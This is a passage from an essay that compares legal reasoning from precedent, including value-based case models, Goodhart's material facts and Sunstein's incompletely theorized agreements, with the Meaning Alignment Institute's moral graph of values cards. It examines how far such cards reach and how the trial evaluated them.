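Bench-Capon illustrates the widening effect with a story about a Polish railway station, where a sign barred people with dogs from the stairway. A peasant arrived with a bear on a leash and was annoyed when the station master refused to let him through, since a bear is not a dog. Read literally, the sign didn't apply to him, but its purpose was presumably to protect the comfort and peace of mind of other passengers, which a bear threatens more than a dog does. A rule's purpose can extend it to a case it doesn't mention, and that case can even be clearer than the ones it does mention.

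Bench-Capon illustrates narrowing with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a park with a by-law against vehicles. A town wants to put a tank there as a war memorial. The tank is plainly a vehicle, but it will never move, so it causes none of the noise, mess or danger that the by-law is meant to prevent. He regards applying the ban to it as pedantry. An ambulance on its way to an emergency is an exception for a different reason. It is as noisy and fast as any other vehicle, but keeping it out would endanger the people the by-law protects.

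A rule can also have several purposes, and a new fact may defeat only one of them. Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, imagines a sign that bans animals from a park. Training makes a guide dog very unlikely to bite anyone, so it may come in. A trained horse may be just as safe, but it still leaves dung on the paths and has to stay out.

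These examples concern written rules, but the hunting cases show the same widening and narrowing of a precedent. The volunteers' case widens *Keeble* because they win without earning a living. *Young* narrows it because Young lost even though he was earning his living, as Keeble was. A ruling for Young would have brought no more fish to market. Someone who knew only that Keeble was earning his living could have got both cases wrong.

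Values also help a court decide whether a difference between two cases matters, and *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) tries to capture this formally. For example, Hitchens points out that Keeble owned his pond. That is a good ground for distinguishing Keeble's case if owning a pond gives a person some claim to the wild ducks that visit it. If it doesn't, Keeble's ownership is as irrelevant as the fact that his case concerned ducks rather than fish.

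How broadly a rule applies depends on which purpose people rank highest. Bench-Capon imagines three parks with the same by-law against vehicles. A recreation ground exists mainly for exercise, an ordinary park for relaxation, and a formal garden for civic pride. Roller skates are arguably vehicles in the garden but not on the recreation ground. He works out which sort of park it is from its other rules, such as whether people may walk on the grass or play ball games. A visitor who knew the by-law and the three values, but not how the park ranked them, couldn't tell whether skates were allowed.

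### Grabmair's test on trade-secret cases

In *Truth and Consequence* (2001), Bench-Capon claims that considering purposes gives precedents more predictive power. In one sense this must be right, since a precedent with a ranking of values attached yields predictions for more cases. But three hunting disputes can't show whether real courts decide those cases as predicted. Chorley and Bench-Capon describe the 2003 model as entirely theoretical and report some empirical work based on it. Grabmair built a different value-based system, VJAP, and compared its predictions with those of several other methods.

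Grabmair used American trade-secret cases, in which a company typically sues someone for misusing its confidential information. In earlier projects, experts had described about 185 such cases using 26 factors, such as whether the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement. He kept the 121 cases that had at least one factor favoring each side, because the others involve no trade-off. Plaintiffs had won 74 of these 121 cases and defendants 47.

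VJAP uses four values: a company's interest in its property, its interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. Each effect of a factor on a value has a weight between 0 and 1. For each case, the program builds arguments that balance these effects and, where it can, cites precedents with similar trade-offs. It then calculates a confidence score for the plaintiff's claim and predicts a win for the plaintiff if the score is above 0.5. To learn the weights, it starts with random ones and repeatedly changes one at random, usually keeping the change only if its predictions for past cases don't get worse.

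Grabmair tested each method in two ways. In the leave-one-out test, he trained the method on 120 cases and had it predict the remaining one, repeating this until it had predicted all 121. In the five-fold test, he divided the cases into five groups and had the method predict each group after training on the other four. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. Naive Bayes and the decision tree are standard machine-learning methods that use the factors but no values, and IBP is an older program that splits a case into legal issues.

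| Method | Leave-one-out | Five-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the plaintiff | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| IBP, as Grabmair rebuilt it | 81.0 | 72.5 |
| Sum of the value weights on each side | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1 | 71.5 |
| VJAP with all precedents | 79.3 | 77.9 |
| VJAP with earlier precedents only | 84.3 | 82.1 |

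The best version of VJAP could cite only cases decided at least a year before the one it was predicting. In the leave-one-out test it got 102 cases right, as many as naive Bayes, and in the five-fold test naive Bayes did slightly better. So there is no sign that values made predictions more accurate than factors alone. But we can't conclude that values contributed nothing, because Grabmair didn't test a version of VJAP that kept the arguments and precedents and dropped only the values.

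He tested a version without precedents, and it did clearly worse than the full system. He concludes that following precedent acts as a kind of fifth value. This result supports the view that values need decided cases to work with. But in the same table, adding up the value weights on each side, without citing any precedent, gave 97 correct predictions in the leave-one-out test, one more than the full system, which counts against that view. Every version learned its weights from past verdicts, so none had to predict a case from values without verdicts, which is all a values card would offer.

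Grabmair (2017) ran no significance tests on these figures because the cases were few, weren't a random sample, and included nine he had used while developing the program. In *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, he claims only that the system is competitive with common machine-learning models on a limited dataset.

Unlike naive Bayes, VJAP gives an argument for each prediction. In *Allen*, the plaintiff had adopted no security measures and still won. In *ILG Industries*, the plaintiff had disclosed its information to outsiders. A program that only matched facts would find little connection between these failings. In both cases, VJAP argued that the plaintiff's product was unique, that this gave it a strong property interest, and that a strong enough interest could make up for imperfect secrecy. This is the food bank's argument from *Keeble*, but generated by a computer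 about real cases. Grabmair found such arguments plausible, though he didn't check whether the courts had reasoned in the same way.

### What a values card would have to supply

To use values to apply a precedent to new facts, all these models need a verdict, the side each factor favors, and an agreed link from each factor to a value.

The ranking of values comes from the verdict. If Keeble's case had never come to court, a lawyer could still have said that productivity and less litigation both matter, but would have had no precedent for ranking one above the other. Bench-Capon and Sartor let a lawyer assert a ranking without a precedent. They call such a ranking arbitrary, but stating it at least makes clear what the two sides are arguing about.

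Directions are easy to assign when every factor reliably helps one side. But in an example Grabmair cites from other researchers, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, yet on a hot day rain may be a reason to go. He found no such combinations among his trade-secret factors. They are probably more common in the questions people ask a chatbot, so whoever assigned the directions would sometimes have to assign them to combinations of facts.

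Bench-Capon shows that the outcome of a case can depend on whether a factor is linked to a value. Suppose a professional hunter shoots ducks on someone else's pond and the owner sues. If owning the pond is linked to the value of property, the owner wins, because property is the highest value in Bench-Capon's ranking. If it isn't, because wild ducks are nobody's property until someone catches them, the hunter wins. The three hunting cases don't settle whether the link exists, but a decision for the pond's owner would. A verdict can therefore show how a factor relates to a value, as well as how two values rank.

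None of these researchers discusses values cards, but it is easy to check a card against their requirements. "Igniting Curiosity", from the parenting scenario, contains no verdict. One of its attentional policies is to look for signs of genuine curiosity, and in the form of a triple this would be

⟨signs of genuine curiosity, ?, curiosity⟩.

In the legal models, a fact is linked to a value through a decision for one side. Keeble's livelihood is connected to productivity because *a decision in his favour* promotes productivity. The card seems to link the thing to notice directly to the value, and participants who approved it presumably agreed with that link, but it leaves out the decision. Signs of curiosity have no connection of the legal kind until somebody decides which advice they favour. The policy of letting the girl make her own choice does have a direction, but it comes without a decision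 in which her freedom to choose prevailed over something else.

If someone recorded verdicts separately, values cards could supply the values that facts and verdicts lack. In the legal models, the researcher usually has to say which values lie behind the factors. Bench-Capon admits that the value of property is only implicit in the hunting judgments, and Grabmair formalised four values for trade-secret law himself. A developer who wanted to do the same for advice to parents or frightened teenagers would have no written judgments to draw on. Interviews with hundreds of people, who then approve a description of what matters to them, are a reasonable substitute.

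The imaginary panel from the discussion of the reason model ranked a boy's undone homework above his programming and his friends online, and so advised limiting his computer time. If the panel had also approved a card about responsibility, and had agreed that the programming promotes learning and the friends promote friendship, its verdict would rank responsibility above learning and friendship.

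That ranking would apply to a boy who does all his homework but no longer keeps his promise to walk a neighbour's dog, because his friends are online at that hour. The original ruling didn't mention dogs, but the advice would again be to limit his computer time. The ranking would not apply to a boy whose homework is undone because his teacher excused him from it after an illness, since he isn't neglecting any responsibility.

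Suppose the panel had instead approved a card about learning, which sounds just as sensible for a ruling about homework. The boy's programming also promotes learning, so learning would be on both sides and would cancel, as productivity did in *Young*. That would leave friendship on one side and nothing on the other, so the panel should have advised against a limit. Unless homework promotes learning much more than programming does, a reader could tell that the card had missed at least part of the panel's reason, but only because the panel had recorded its verdict and the facts on both sides.

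## What sets the reach of a card in the moral graph

Someone has to decide how to describe an old case before using a value to apply that case's verdict to a new one. The standard illustration is the ginger beer case, *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1932. A friend had bought Mrs Donoghue the drink with the snail in it. The Supreme Court of Western Australia notes in an account of the case that if she had bought it herself, she could have sued the retailer for breach of contract. Instead she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, and the House of Lords let her claim go ahead.

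On the same facts, a later court could treat this as a ruling about snails in opaque bottles, which would help only other people who find one. It could treat it as a ruling about manufacturers whose products contain a hidden danger, which would also help a woman whose hair dye burned her scalp. Or it could build on the moral argument of Lord Atkin, one of the judges. According to Scottish Archives for Schools, he drew on the story of the Good Samaritan and argued that a manufacturer must take reasonable care not to do what would foreseeably injure "your neighbour". If the court took this as a principle about careless harm in general, the ruling would also help a pedestrian knocked over by a cyclist.

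### The facts that hold a ruling in place

In Goodhart's theory, the binding part of a case consists of its material facts and the decision on them, so the choice among such readings belongs to the judge. "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law," he wrote. Lücke (1989) recounts one of Goodhart's examples in *Ratio Decidendi*. In *Hambrook v Stokes*, a woman died of shock after seeing a car accident that threatened her child, and her husband recovered damages from the careless defendant. Goodhart thought that whether a mere bystander's family could also recover depended on how the judge had treated the fact that the woman was the child's mother. If the judge had dismissed that fact as immaterial, even by implication, the bystander's family would recover.

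Lücke points out that judges often state their rulings too broadly, and later courts have to cut them back. Those courts can do this because lawyers read the general words of a judgment in light of its facts. When a court gave no reasons, Goodhart treated every fact in its record as material unless it was obviously irrelevant, so the ruling reached only a little beyond the case itself.

Readers assume that a values card has no limits beyond those it states, whereas lawyers read an unexplained verdict as covering little beyond its own facts. The "Religious Adherence" card doesn't mention Christianity, so it covers every religion. A reader can't use the facts to narrow it, because the card has none.

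The moral graph includes the scenarios, so a reader could look up the girl's message and learn that she was a Christian. But the reader still wouldn't know whether the participant treated her religion, her age or neither as material. It doesn't matter that the designers invented the girl. Nobody ever proved that there was a snail in Mrs Donoghue's bottle either, and lawyers only need to know which facts the court assumed and what it decided on them.

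In MGE, the reach of a card depends on how the system merges it with other cards, labels the votes about it, and looks it up when a new message arrives. No single person makes the choice that Goodhart gave to the judge.

### When two cards become one

The trial's pool of cards started empty. To search it for a match to a new card, the system used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a program measure how close two texts are in meaning. Klingefjord and colleagues embedded only the attentional policies, not the title or summary. A language model then checked whether any of the nearby cards expressed the same value, using four criteria that all had to hold.

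Suppose the participant in the abortion interview had got her way, and her new card had the same four policies as "Religious Adherence" but a summary limiting it to Christian users. Suppose the original card was also already in the pool. The table applies the criteria to the two cards.

| Criterion for merging two cards | Would it hold here? |
|---|---|
| Someone following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other. | Probably. The policies are identical, and the limit concerns whom to use them with. |
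| The writer of one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. | No. She said that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist adhere to their faith would violate her own. |
| The cards have roughly the same level of detail. | Arguably |
| Both writers would regard any difference in the policies as an oversight and correct it in the same way. | Yes, since the policies don't differ. |

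The cards stay separate if they fail even one criterion, so the second criterion ought to protect her limit. But a language model applies that criterion by predicting how she would feel about a card she hasn't seen, and it can take her limit into account only if her own card includes it. In the real interview, she stated the limit after seeing her card, and the card didn't change.

If the model matches a new card to an existing one, the new card never enters the graph, and any limit stated only on that card is lost. The first person to express a value therefore in effect chooses its wording for everyone who comes later. About 485 people reached a card and the finished graph had 85 values, an average of nearly six people per value.

 

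Merging can also add a limit. If the first person to write a card restricts it to teenagers, a later participant who meant their own value to apply to everybody may accept the restricted card as close enough.

The designers think they could raise the share of participants who feel well represented by their merged card from 95% to 99%. But that figure is about a card's content, not where it applies. The participant in the abortion interview also began with "Yes exactly." To find out whether merging had changed a card's reach, the designers would have to name some other users and ask participants whether the card should also guide ChatGPT's replies to those users. The limits aren't entirely lost, because an auditor can trace each value back to individual participants' input. But a model that uses the graph receives the card without the interviews behind it.

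### Contexts belong to the votes

The designers meant the context to limit a card's reach. In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that contexts could confine each value to a certain part of a conversation, so that no value would be "pushed too hard or universalized", but it qualified this hope with "if this works".

A context is attached to an edge, however, and not to a card. In simplified form, an edge is a triple

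(c, A, B),

which records that participants consider value B wiser than value A in context c. It tells a developer which of the two cards to prefer when c is present. It leaves open whether B is any use when c is absent. Participants agreed, for example, that "Igniting Curiosity" is wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" when the issue is motivation. Suppose a parent writes that her son keeps running into the road. The issue is now safety, and this edge gives no reason to prefer discipline, but it doesn't confine curiosity to questions of motivation either.

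Some pairs of cards have no edge between them. Participants judged neither "Igniting Curiosity" nor a value about fostering a healthy family environment to be better, because each matters in its own way. If limiting a boy's computer time would calm the household but bore the boy, the graph doesn't rank the two concerns. Klingefjord and colleagues accept such gaps and leave the choice to the model's discretion.

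A language model writes the contexts, and it can describe the same scenario in broader or narrower terms. Two examples from the Institute's report, "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make", both fit the girl's message. The first also covers a man who has just lost his job, and the second covers nearly everyone who asks for advice. A participant votes on an edge after reading a short story, also written by the model, about someone who moves from one value to the other in that context. The participant can answer that this person became wiser, that they did not, or that it is hard to be sure. A participant who thinks the change would be wise for a frightened teenager but foolish for an adult cannot narrow the context, and has to vote on the edge as it stands.

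So the language model makes much of the choice that Goodhart assigned to the judge, and participants can only veto it. Because a language model writes the cards, the designers can also "tune their level of specificity" to make them generalise to new situations, which they list as an advantage. A developer could therefore extend a card's reach by changing a line in a prompt, whereas a judge who wants a ruling to reach further has to defend the wider version in a published judgment.

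### Looking up a card for a new message

The lookup works on descriptions too. A model reads the new conversation, writes a phrase describing its context, and matches that phrase to the contexts stored on the graph's edges. It then takes the highest-ranked card for the matching context. The designers rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A card ranks higher if participants judged it wiser than other cards, especially if those cards had themselves been judged wiser than others.

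Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate this with the conversation about Ritalin, in which one of them played the parent. The parent first writes that their child doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin, then adds that he hates how it makes him feel and is bored in school. Finally, the parent describes being overwhelmed, because his teachers get angry when he doesn't take it and there seem to be few alternatives.

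None of the trial's three scenarios involves medicine, so the card's reach depends on how GPT-4 described the parent's problem. The descriptions in this table are invented, but each fits that problem.

| Possible context | Nearest scenario in the trial |
|---|---|
| When a child resists what a parent asks of him | The boy who won't do his homework |
| When the user is in distress | The girl considering an abortion |
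| When a patient wants to stop a prescribed treatment | None |

Under the first description, the parent gets the wisdom of people who were thinking about homework. "Igniting Curiosity" might even look like a good fit because her son is bored. A judge who had ruled on the homework case would probably distinguish it, since no doctor had prescribed the homework and nobody's health depended on it. The lookup misses these differences because they are not in the phrases it compares. The third description is the most useful because it would show that the participants never considered anything like this. But a search for the nearest match always returns something unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

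Lawyers also find precedents by searching for phrases. They then read the case, and if they overlook a difference, the other side's lawyer will point it out. A developer could add a similar step by showing the model the scenario behind each card and asking whether the new message differs in a way that matters. The scenarios are already in the graph, so this would take little extra work.

The designers look up a new card whenever the context changes. If a user who began by asking for advice starts to panic, a card about distress can replace the earlier one, which seems right for choosing a tone. But when the parent writes that she is overwhelmed, she is still asking the same question about the Ritalin. Similarly, a judge may give a crying litigant a short break, but the same precedents will govern her case afterward.

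Klingefjord and colleagues write that the collected values are "used to good effect" in this dialogue and count it as evidence that cards generalise. The dialogue shows that the procedure can run on a subject the participants never discussed, but not how much the cards contributed, because there is no version in which GPT-4 answered the same parent without them. They compare it with Claude 2.1 using its written constitution, but both the model and the principles are different, so either could explain why Claude's replies were more timid.

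### What the 38 percent figures can show

In the trial, participants chose a scenario, then saw its cards mixed with cards from the other two scenarios and selected the ones they thought would be wise to apply in their own. When shown a card from their own scenario, they selected it 38.2% of the time, compared with 38.3% for cards from the other scenarios.

Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise. They argue that if a card were tied to the question that prompted it, participants would have selected only cards from their own scenario. The figures rule out that extreme possibility, since people who had considered a pregnant girl were willing to use a value that someone else had expressed about homework or rioters.

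But the same figures would appear if the cards did not distinguish between cases at all. An instruction to be thoughtful would probably be as popular in one scenario as in another, and it would give little guidance in any of them. A precedent that applied equally well to every dispute would be useless to a court, since understanding a ruling includes knowing where it stops applying. This explanation of the figures requires only that a card's appeal didn't depend on the scenario. Participants could still prefer some cards to others, and they clearly did, since they turned down more than three in five.

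The way the system chose the cards makes it impossible to tell these readings apart. It first collected the 12 newest cards and the 12 "hottest", those selected most often relative to how often they were shown. It then ranked these by how close their embeddings were to that of the participant's own value, and showed the participant the top six. A participant who cared about helping the girl think for herself would therefore see cards about helping people think for themselves, whichever scenario they came from. The system would tend not to show cards from other scenarios that plainly didn't fit the girl's message, so participants would have no chance to reject them.

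Suppose that there are 24 candidate cards, eight from the participant's own scenario and 16 from the others (the numbers are invented). Participants would select each of the eight 38% of the time. Of the 16, four resemble the participant's own value and would also do well, at 38%, while the other 12 don't fit the scenario and would get only 5%. If participants saw all 24, the average for cards from other scenarios would be

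(4 × 38% + 12 × 5%) / 16 ≈ 13%.

If the ranking leaves only cards that resemble the participant's value, the 12 that don't fit drop out and the average rises to 38%. The table compares this with cards equally popular in every scenario. In each cell, the first figure is for the participant's own scenario and the second is for the others.

| Cards that participants see | If cards fit some cases and not others | If cards don't discriminate |
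|---|---|---|
| Only those most similar to their own value | 38% and 38% | 38% and 38% |
| All 24 candidates | 38% and 13% | 38% and 38% |

The trial used only the kind of selection in the top row, where the two readings predict the same result. The designers would have learned much more by showing participants a random selection of cards. An even better design would test one card in many scenarios, including some where people ought to reject it. If people chose "Igniting Curiosity" for the homework question and rejected it for the boy who runs into the road, that would be evidence that the card has a limited reach. The Institute has published data from the trial, so someone could check whether individual cards varied in popularity between the three scenarios, though the similarity ranking would still affect who saw which card.

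### The same card in different models

A card affects users only through the model that reads it, and two models may read it differently. Edelman and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of values written as plain text. They write that someone who knows how a system behaves with principles A and B can't predict how it will behave with A, B and C. They compare plain text to a programming language without a type system, the set of rules that prevents errors such as adding a number to a name.

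They offer this as an argument, not an experimental finding, and it applies to values cards too. A type system can ensure that a programmer enters a number where the program needs one, but not that the number is correct. Similarly, the card format ensures that "SIGNS of genuine curiosity" is something to look for, but a model still has to decide what counts as a sign and what to do about it.

Kirgis (2025) asked models from most of the major providers for moral judgments and analysed them using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that morality rests on several foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different foundations from one another, and from a nationally representative sample of people. This is indirect evidence about how much models might differ when applying a card, because Kirgis studied the models' own judgments and did not give them a common principle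 to apply. But if a card leaves the advice open, those differences will presumably affect the advice. A model that puts more weight on authority might read "Igniting Curiosity" and still tell the parent to limit the boy's computer time, while another might tell her to leave him alone.

*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) addresses the question more directly, because it tested the same written frameworks for moral reasoning on models of different sizes. One prompt combined the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values with care ethics, and another asked for reasoning from first principles. The results depended on both the model and the prompt. Mistral-7B, a small model, became competitive with larger ones when the prompt structured its reasoning, and the difference between the two frameworks shrank as model size increased.

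These experiments measured how often each model gave the answer that a dataset counted as correct, not how often the models agreed. Two models that each get 80% of the questions right could disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different questions. The flipped-preference test by Findeis and colleagues is more direct because it gave two models the same principles for the same task. GPT-4o's choices improved, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's stayed at chance. That may only show that the older model was worse at following instructions, and newer models may differ much less.

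Researchers could test values cards in the same way by giving several current models the same fifty messages from parents, recording whether each reply recommends limiting the child's computer time, and counting how often the models agree. They could then repeat the test with "Igniting Curiosity" in the prompt. If agreement didn't rise, the practical advice would still depend on which model was used. That might be acceptable for a chatbot meant to help parents think, but it would be a poor way to ensure that similar parents get similar advice.

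### What became of the larger graph

Three scenarios could not reveal much about reach, and the designers planned to collect more. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a graph based on 100 cases, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting and interviewing them would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph. When users found a case that the model handled badly, they would name the values they wished it had used, and the graph would grow. This part of the plan most resembles the common law, in which courts gradually work out how far earlier rulings reach by deciding hard cases. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues reported that they were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether users preferred it.

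Two documents from before the 2024 paper describe something rather different. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data according to the same theories of moral learning, train an open model on it, and have crowd workers evaluate the result. He expected this to take four to six months and to produce a model, a dataset and an academic paper. The main risk he named was that a moral graph might have to be bigger than the team anticipated before it improved on existing methods. In his final report on the grant, he wrote that the rest of the money came from other sources, but he gave no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", which presumably means that language models would supply the values in place of participants.

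The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 trained on synthetic conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, the Institute used a chain of prompts to identify which considerations mattered in the user's situation and to write a reply that took them into account. In its description of the model, the Institute doesn't mention a moral graph or any participants, and it says there is no accompanying paper. It also doesn't report whether people preferred the model, which the designers had hoped to find out. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues still illustrated MGE with the original trial, and they described the wider family of approaches that includes MGE as "still mostly theoretical".

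WiseLLama-8B doesn't have to carry anyone's value from an old case to a new one, because the considerations in its training data were written afresh for each conversation. But it labels passages of its replies with the kind of situation and the consideration that inspired them, which would be useful in a moral graph. In the Institute's example, a passage about the adrenaline rush of extreme sports is labelled with the situation "forbidden thrills" and the consideration of feeling fully alive. A values card records the consideration without any reply. If participants had approved labelled replies like this one, a later reader could at least see what each consideration had been taken to support, and in what kind of case.

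## Whose reason a shared value records

A judge who signs an opinion gives reasons for a decision they also took part in. Lord Denning explained why courts should enforce Mr Merritt's promise to his wife, and he voted to enforce it. People who share a node in the moral graph may not agree on an outcome. One participant might want ChatGPT to talk the Christian girl out of an abortion and another might want it to help her arrange one, yet both could approve a card about helping her think through what matters to her.

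The Meaning Alignment Institute counts this as a success. It reported that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values ChatGPT should use in answering the girl "despite having different views about abortion itself". Its explanation is that people agree more about what a model should take into account than about how it should respond. It makes the same point about the World Values Survey, in which 60,000 people rate statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith." Some agree and some don't, but the researchers never ask what ways of living each side thinks faith or science protects. The Institute suspects that if they did, the two sides might turn out to have much more in common.

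For evidence, the Institute searched its voting data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat backed different values and both judged the same third value wiser than their own, and it found many. But each case requires only one voter from each party, so among hundreds of participants such cases could be common even if most Republicans and Democrats never converged.

People might share the value on a card called "Informed Autonomy" and still make opposite choices about abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues looked for abortion interviews in which the participant mentioned having had an abortion or having considered one. They found 60, which had produced 20 different values. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common, at 22%, or about 13 interviews. The search did not separate women who had ended a pregnancy from women who had considered it and decided not to. If both groups are among the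 13, the card describes something they all care about but doesn't explain why their choices differed.

### Agreeing on the principle or on the result

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when the people who reach it haven't settled every step from a general theory to a particular conclusion. They may leave either the theory or the conclusion unsettled. People often accept a general principle without agreeing on what it requires. In one of Sunstein's examples, they know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

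Judges usually agree on who wins and on a modest explanation, without taking up the deeper theory. Two judges can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense and applies to the defendant without sharing a theory of criminal punishment. Sunstein thinks a legal system needs such agreements because judges have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. Judges also show respect for one another by not attacking each other's deepest commitments when the case doesn't require it.

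Values cards fall between a grand principle and a result. "Igniting Curiosity" is much more specific than a belief in education, but two people who approve it may disagree about why curiosity matters and about whether to limit the boy's computer time. Sunstein describes legal principles in the same way. People may accept that the government can restrict speech only if it shows a clear and present danger, and still disagree about the principle's foundations and about whether it lets the government stop a particular speech by a Ku Klux Klan member.

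Somebody has to decide about the speech. Sunstein points out that when people have agreed only on a principle, much of this work falls to others who never joined the agreement. American legislators, for example, have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving the agencies to work out what that means. In MGE, the model, or the person who rates its replies, has to do this interpreting.

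Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds that agreements on abstractions are crucial for making a constitution, while agreements on particular practices are crucial for living under one. The Meaning Alignment Institute presents the moral graph as an improvement on the written constitutions developers give AI models, and the graph is certainly more detailed. In Sunstein's terms, though, its participants have still done the work of drafters rather than judges.

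Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, applies Sunstein's ideas to AI. Like Edelman and colleagues, he objects that an instruction to be "helpful" leaves the model to interpret the word. He concludes that both principles and cases are needed, because a principle gets its meaning from being applied and also gives structure to comparisons between cases. Values cards leave the model less to interpret than "helpful" does, but they provide only principles, without cases.

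It isn't obvious that MGE could have done what judges do. Participants who disagree about abortion may not agree that any one reply to the girl is right, whereas judges can settle a case by majority vote and bind the losing side. The MGE trial also seems to have produced some of the respect that Sunstein values. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 75.2% of participants gained respect for the others and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. Both figures might have been lower if participants had spent the 15 minutes arguing over what ChatGPT should tell her.

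### Three participants and two considerations

Even when a group agrees on which considerations matter, voting on each one and combining the results can produce a verdict that most members reject. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain it with an example from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993). Three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The first judge thinks there was a contract but no breach. The second thinks the defendant's conduct would have been a breach but there was no valid contract. The third thinks there was both. Two judges find a contract and two find a breach, so combining the votes makes the defendant liable, although only one judge thinks he is.

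The same can happen with the boy who won't do his homework. In this invented example, three participants agree that ChatGPT should advise limiting his computer time if and only if the computer is keeping him from his homework and he would accept a limit without a serious rift with his parent.

| Participant | Is the computer keeping him from his homework? | Would he accept a limit? | Advise a limit? |
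|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although nobody in the table has reasoned badly, ChatGPT should advise a limit if a developer counts the votes on the two considerations, but not if the developer counts the votes on the advice.

With more considerations, a group that adds up its members' views on each one can even reach a decision that every member opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so the group must buy the device, but each employee rejects a different condition and therefore opposes the purchase.

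Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure satisfying a few undemanding conditions can always turn individuals' rational judgments into a rational set of judgments for the group. By "rational" they mean that the judgments cover every question, don't contradict each other, and include whatever follows from them. A group may have to overrule its majority on one question to keep its views consistent. Kornhauser and Sager suggest that a court in this position discuss the problem openly and hold a "metavote" on how to decide, after considering such things as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more.

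MGE's participants couldn't hold a metavote, because nobody collects their votes on the advice or their answers on the considerations. An attentional policy might be to look for signs that the computer is crowding out the boy's homework, or that he and his parent can agree on a limit. Ana, Ben and Cara would all approve a card with these policies. In the table, the card would supply the headings of the middle columns but none of the answers underneath.

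Leaving the answers blank is sensible when they depend on facts about the user. Ana and Ben have never met the boy, and his parent probably knows whether he would accept a limit, so a chatbot that asked the parent would do better than one that relied on a vote among strangers. But with the girl's message, participants might agree that ChatGPT should consider what is at stake for the baby and disagree about whether the baby has a soul, which asking the girl couldn't settle. The model would have to take a view itself or avoid the subject, and an auditor who checked its reply against the card couldn't tell which participants it had sided with.

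### When judges agree on the result but not the reason

Ana and Ben outvote Cara, but for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason. Courts regularly divide this way, reaching a verdict without a reason that most of the judges accept.

The US Supreme Court laid down a rule for such cases in *Marks v United States* (1977). The defendants were charged with transporting obscene material. At the time of the alleged transport, the leading precedent was *Memoirs v Massachusetts* (1966), in which three of the nine justices had held that the Constitution protects a publication unless it is "utterly without redeeming social value". Justices Black and Douglas had agreed with the result because they thought the state could never suppress such material, and Justice Stewart because he thought it could suppress only "hardcore pornography". In 1973, before the defendants came to trial, the Court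 adopted a new test that made convictions easier.

The defendants wanted the jury to apply the 1966 test. An appeals court refused, reasoning that a test with only three votes had never become law. The Supreme Court disagreed. It ruled that when no single rationale has the support of five justices, lower courts may treat the position of those who agreed with the result "on the narrowest grounds" as the holding. That position was the three justices' test, so the defendants were entitled to have the jury apply it.

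The rule works well for *Memoirs* because the justices' positions fit inside one another. Black and Douglas would have protected everything, including whatever the three justices' test protected. So whenever that test required a court to protect a book, at least five of the *Memoirs* justices would have agreed with the result.

Ana's and Ben's reasons don't fit together in this way. Ana's covers boys who would fight a limit, and Ben's covers boys whose real problem isn't the computer. Neither group contains the other, so neither reason is narrower. A combined ruling against limits for boys who fit both descriptions wouldn't explain Ana and Ben's verdict, because neither of them thinks this boy fits both.

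The narrowest ground can also belong to a single judge whose reasoning the other eight reject, and lower courts would then have to follow that reasoning. Which ground is narrowest also depends on which way the case came out. The three justices' test in *Memoirs* was the narrowest ground for ruling in favour of publication because it protected the fewest publications. Since it therefore let the state suppress the most, it would have been a broad ground for ruling against publication.

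A reader therefore needs the verdict to apply the Supreme Court's rule. The verdict shows which judges' reasons count, since the rule leaves out the dissenters, and in which direction to measure how narrow those reasons are. A reader with only a shared values card can't determine either.

If MGE recorded verdicts, a version of the narrowest-grounds rule could have helped the participant in the abortion interview. Suppose she wanted ChatGPT to help the Christian girl follow her faith but would want the same only for other Christians, while another participant wanted it for believers of any religion. Under the rule, their agreement would cover Christians and leave open how ChatGPT should answer a Muslim girl. The "Religious Adherence" card that entered the moral graph instead covers believers of any religion, as the second participant wanted.

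### What people read before they vote

The designers use edges between cards as well as shared cards. An edge between two cards could narrow down what a group has agreed on, as a court does when it decides which of two principles matters more.

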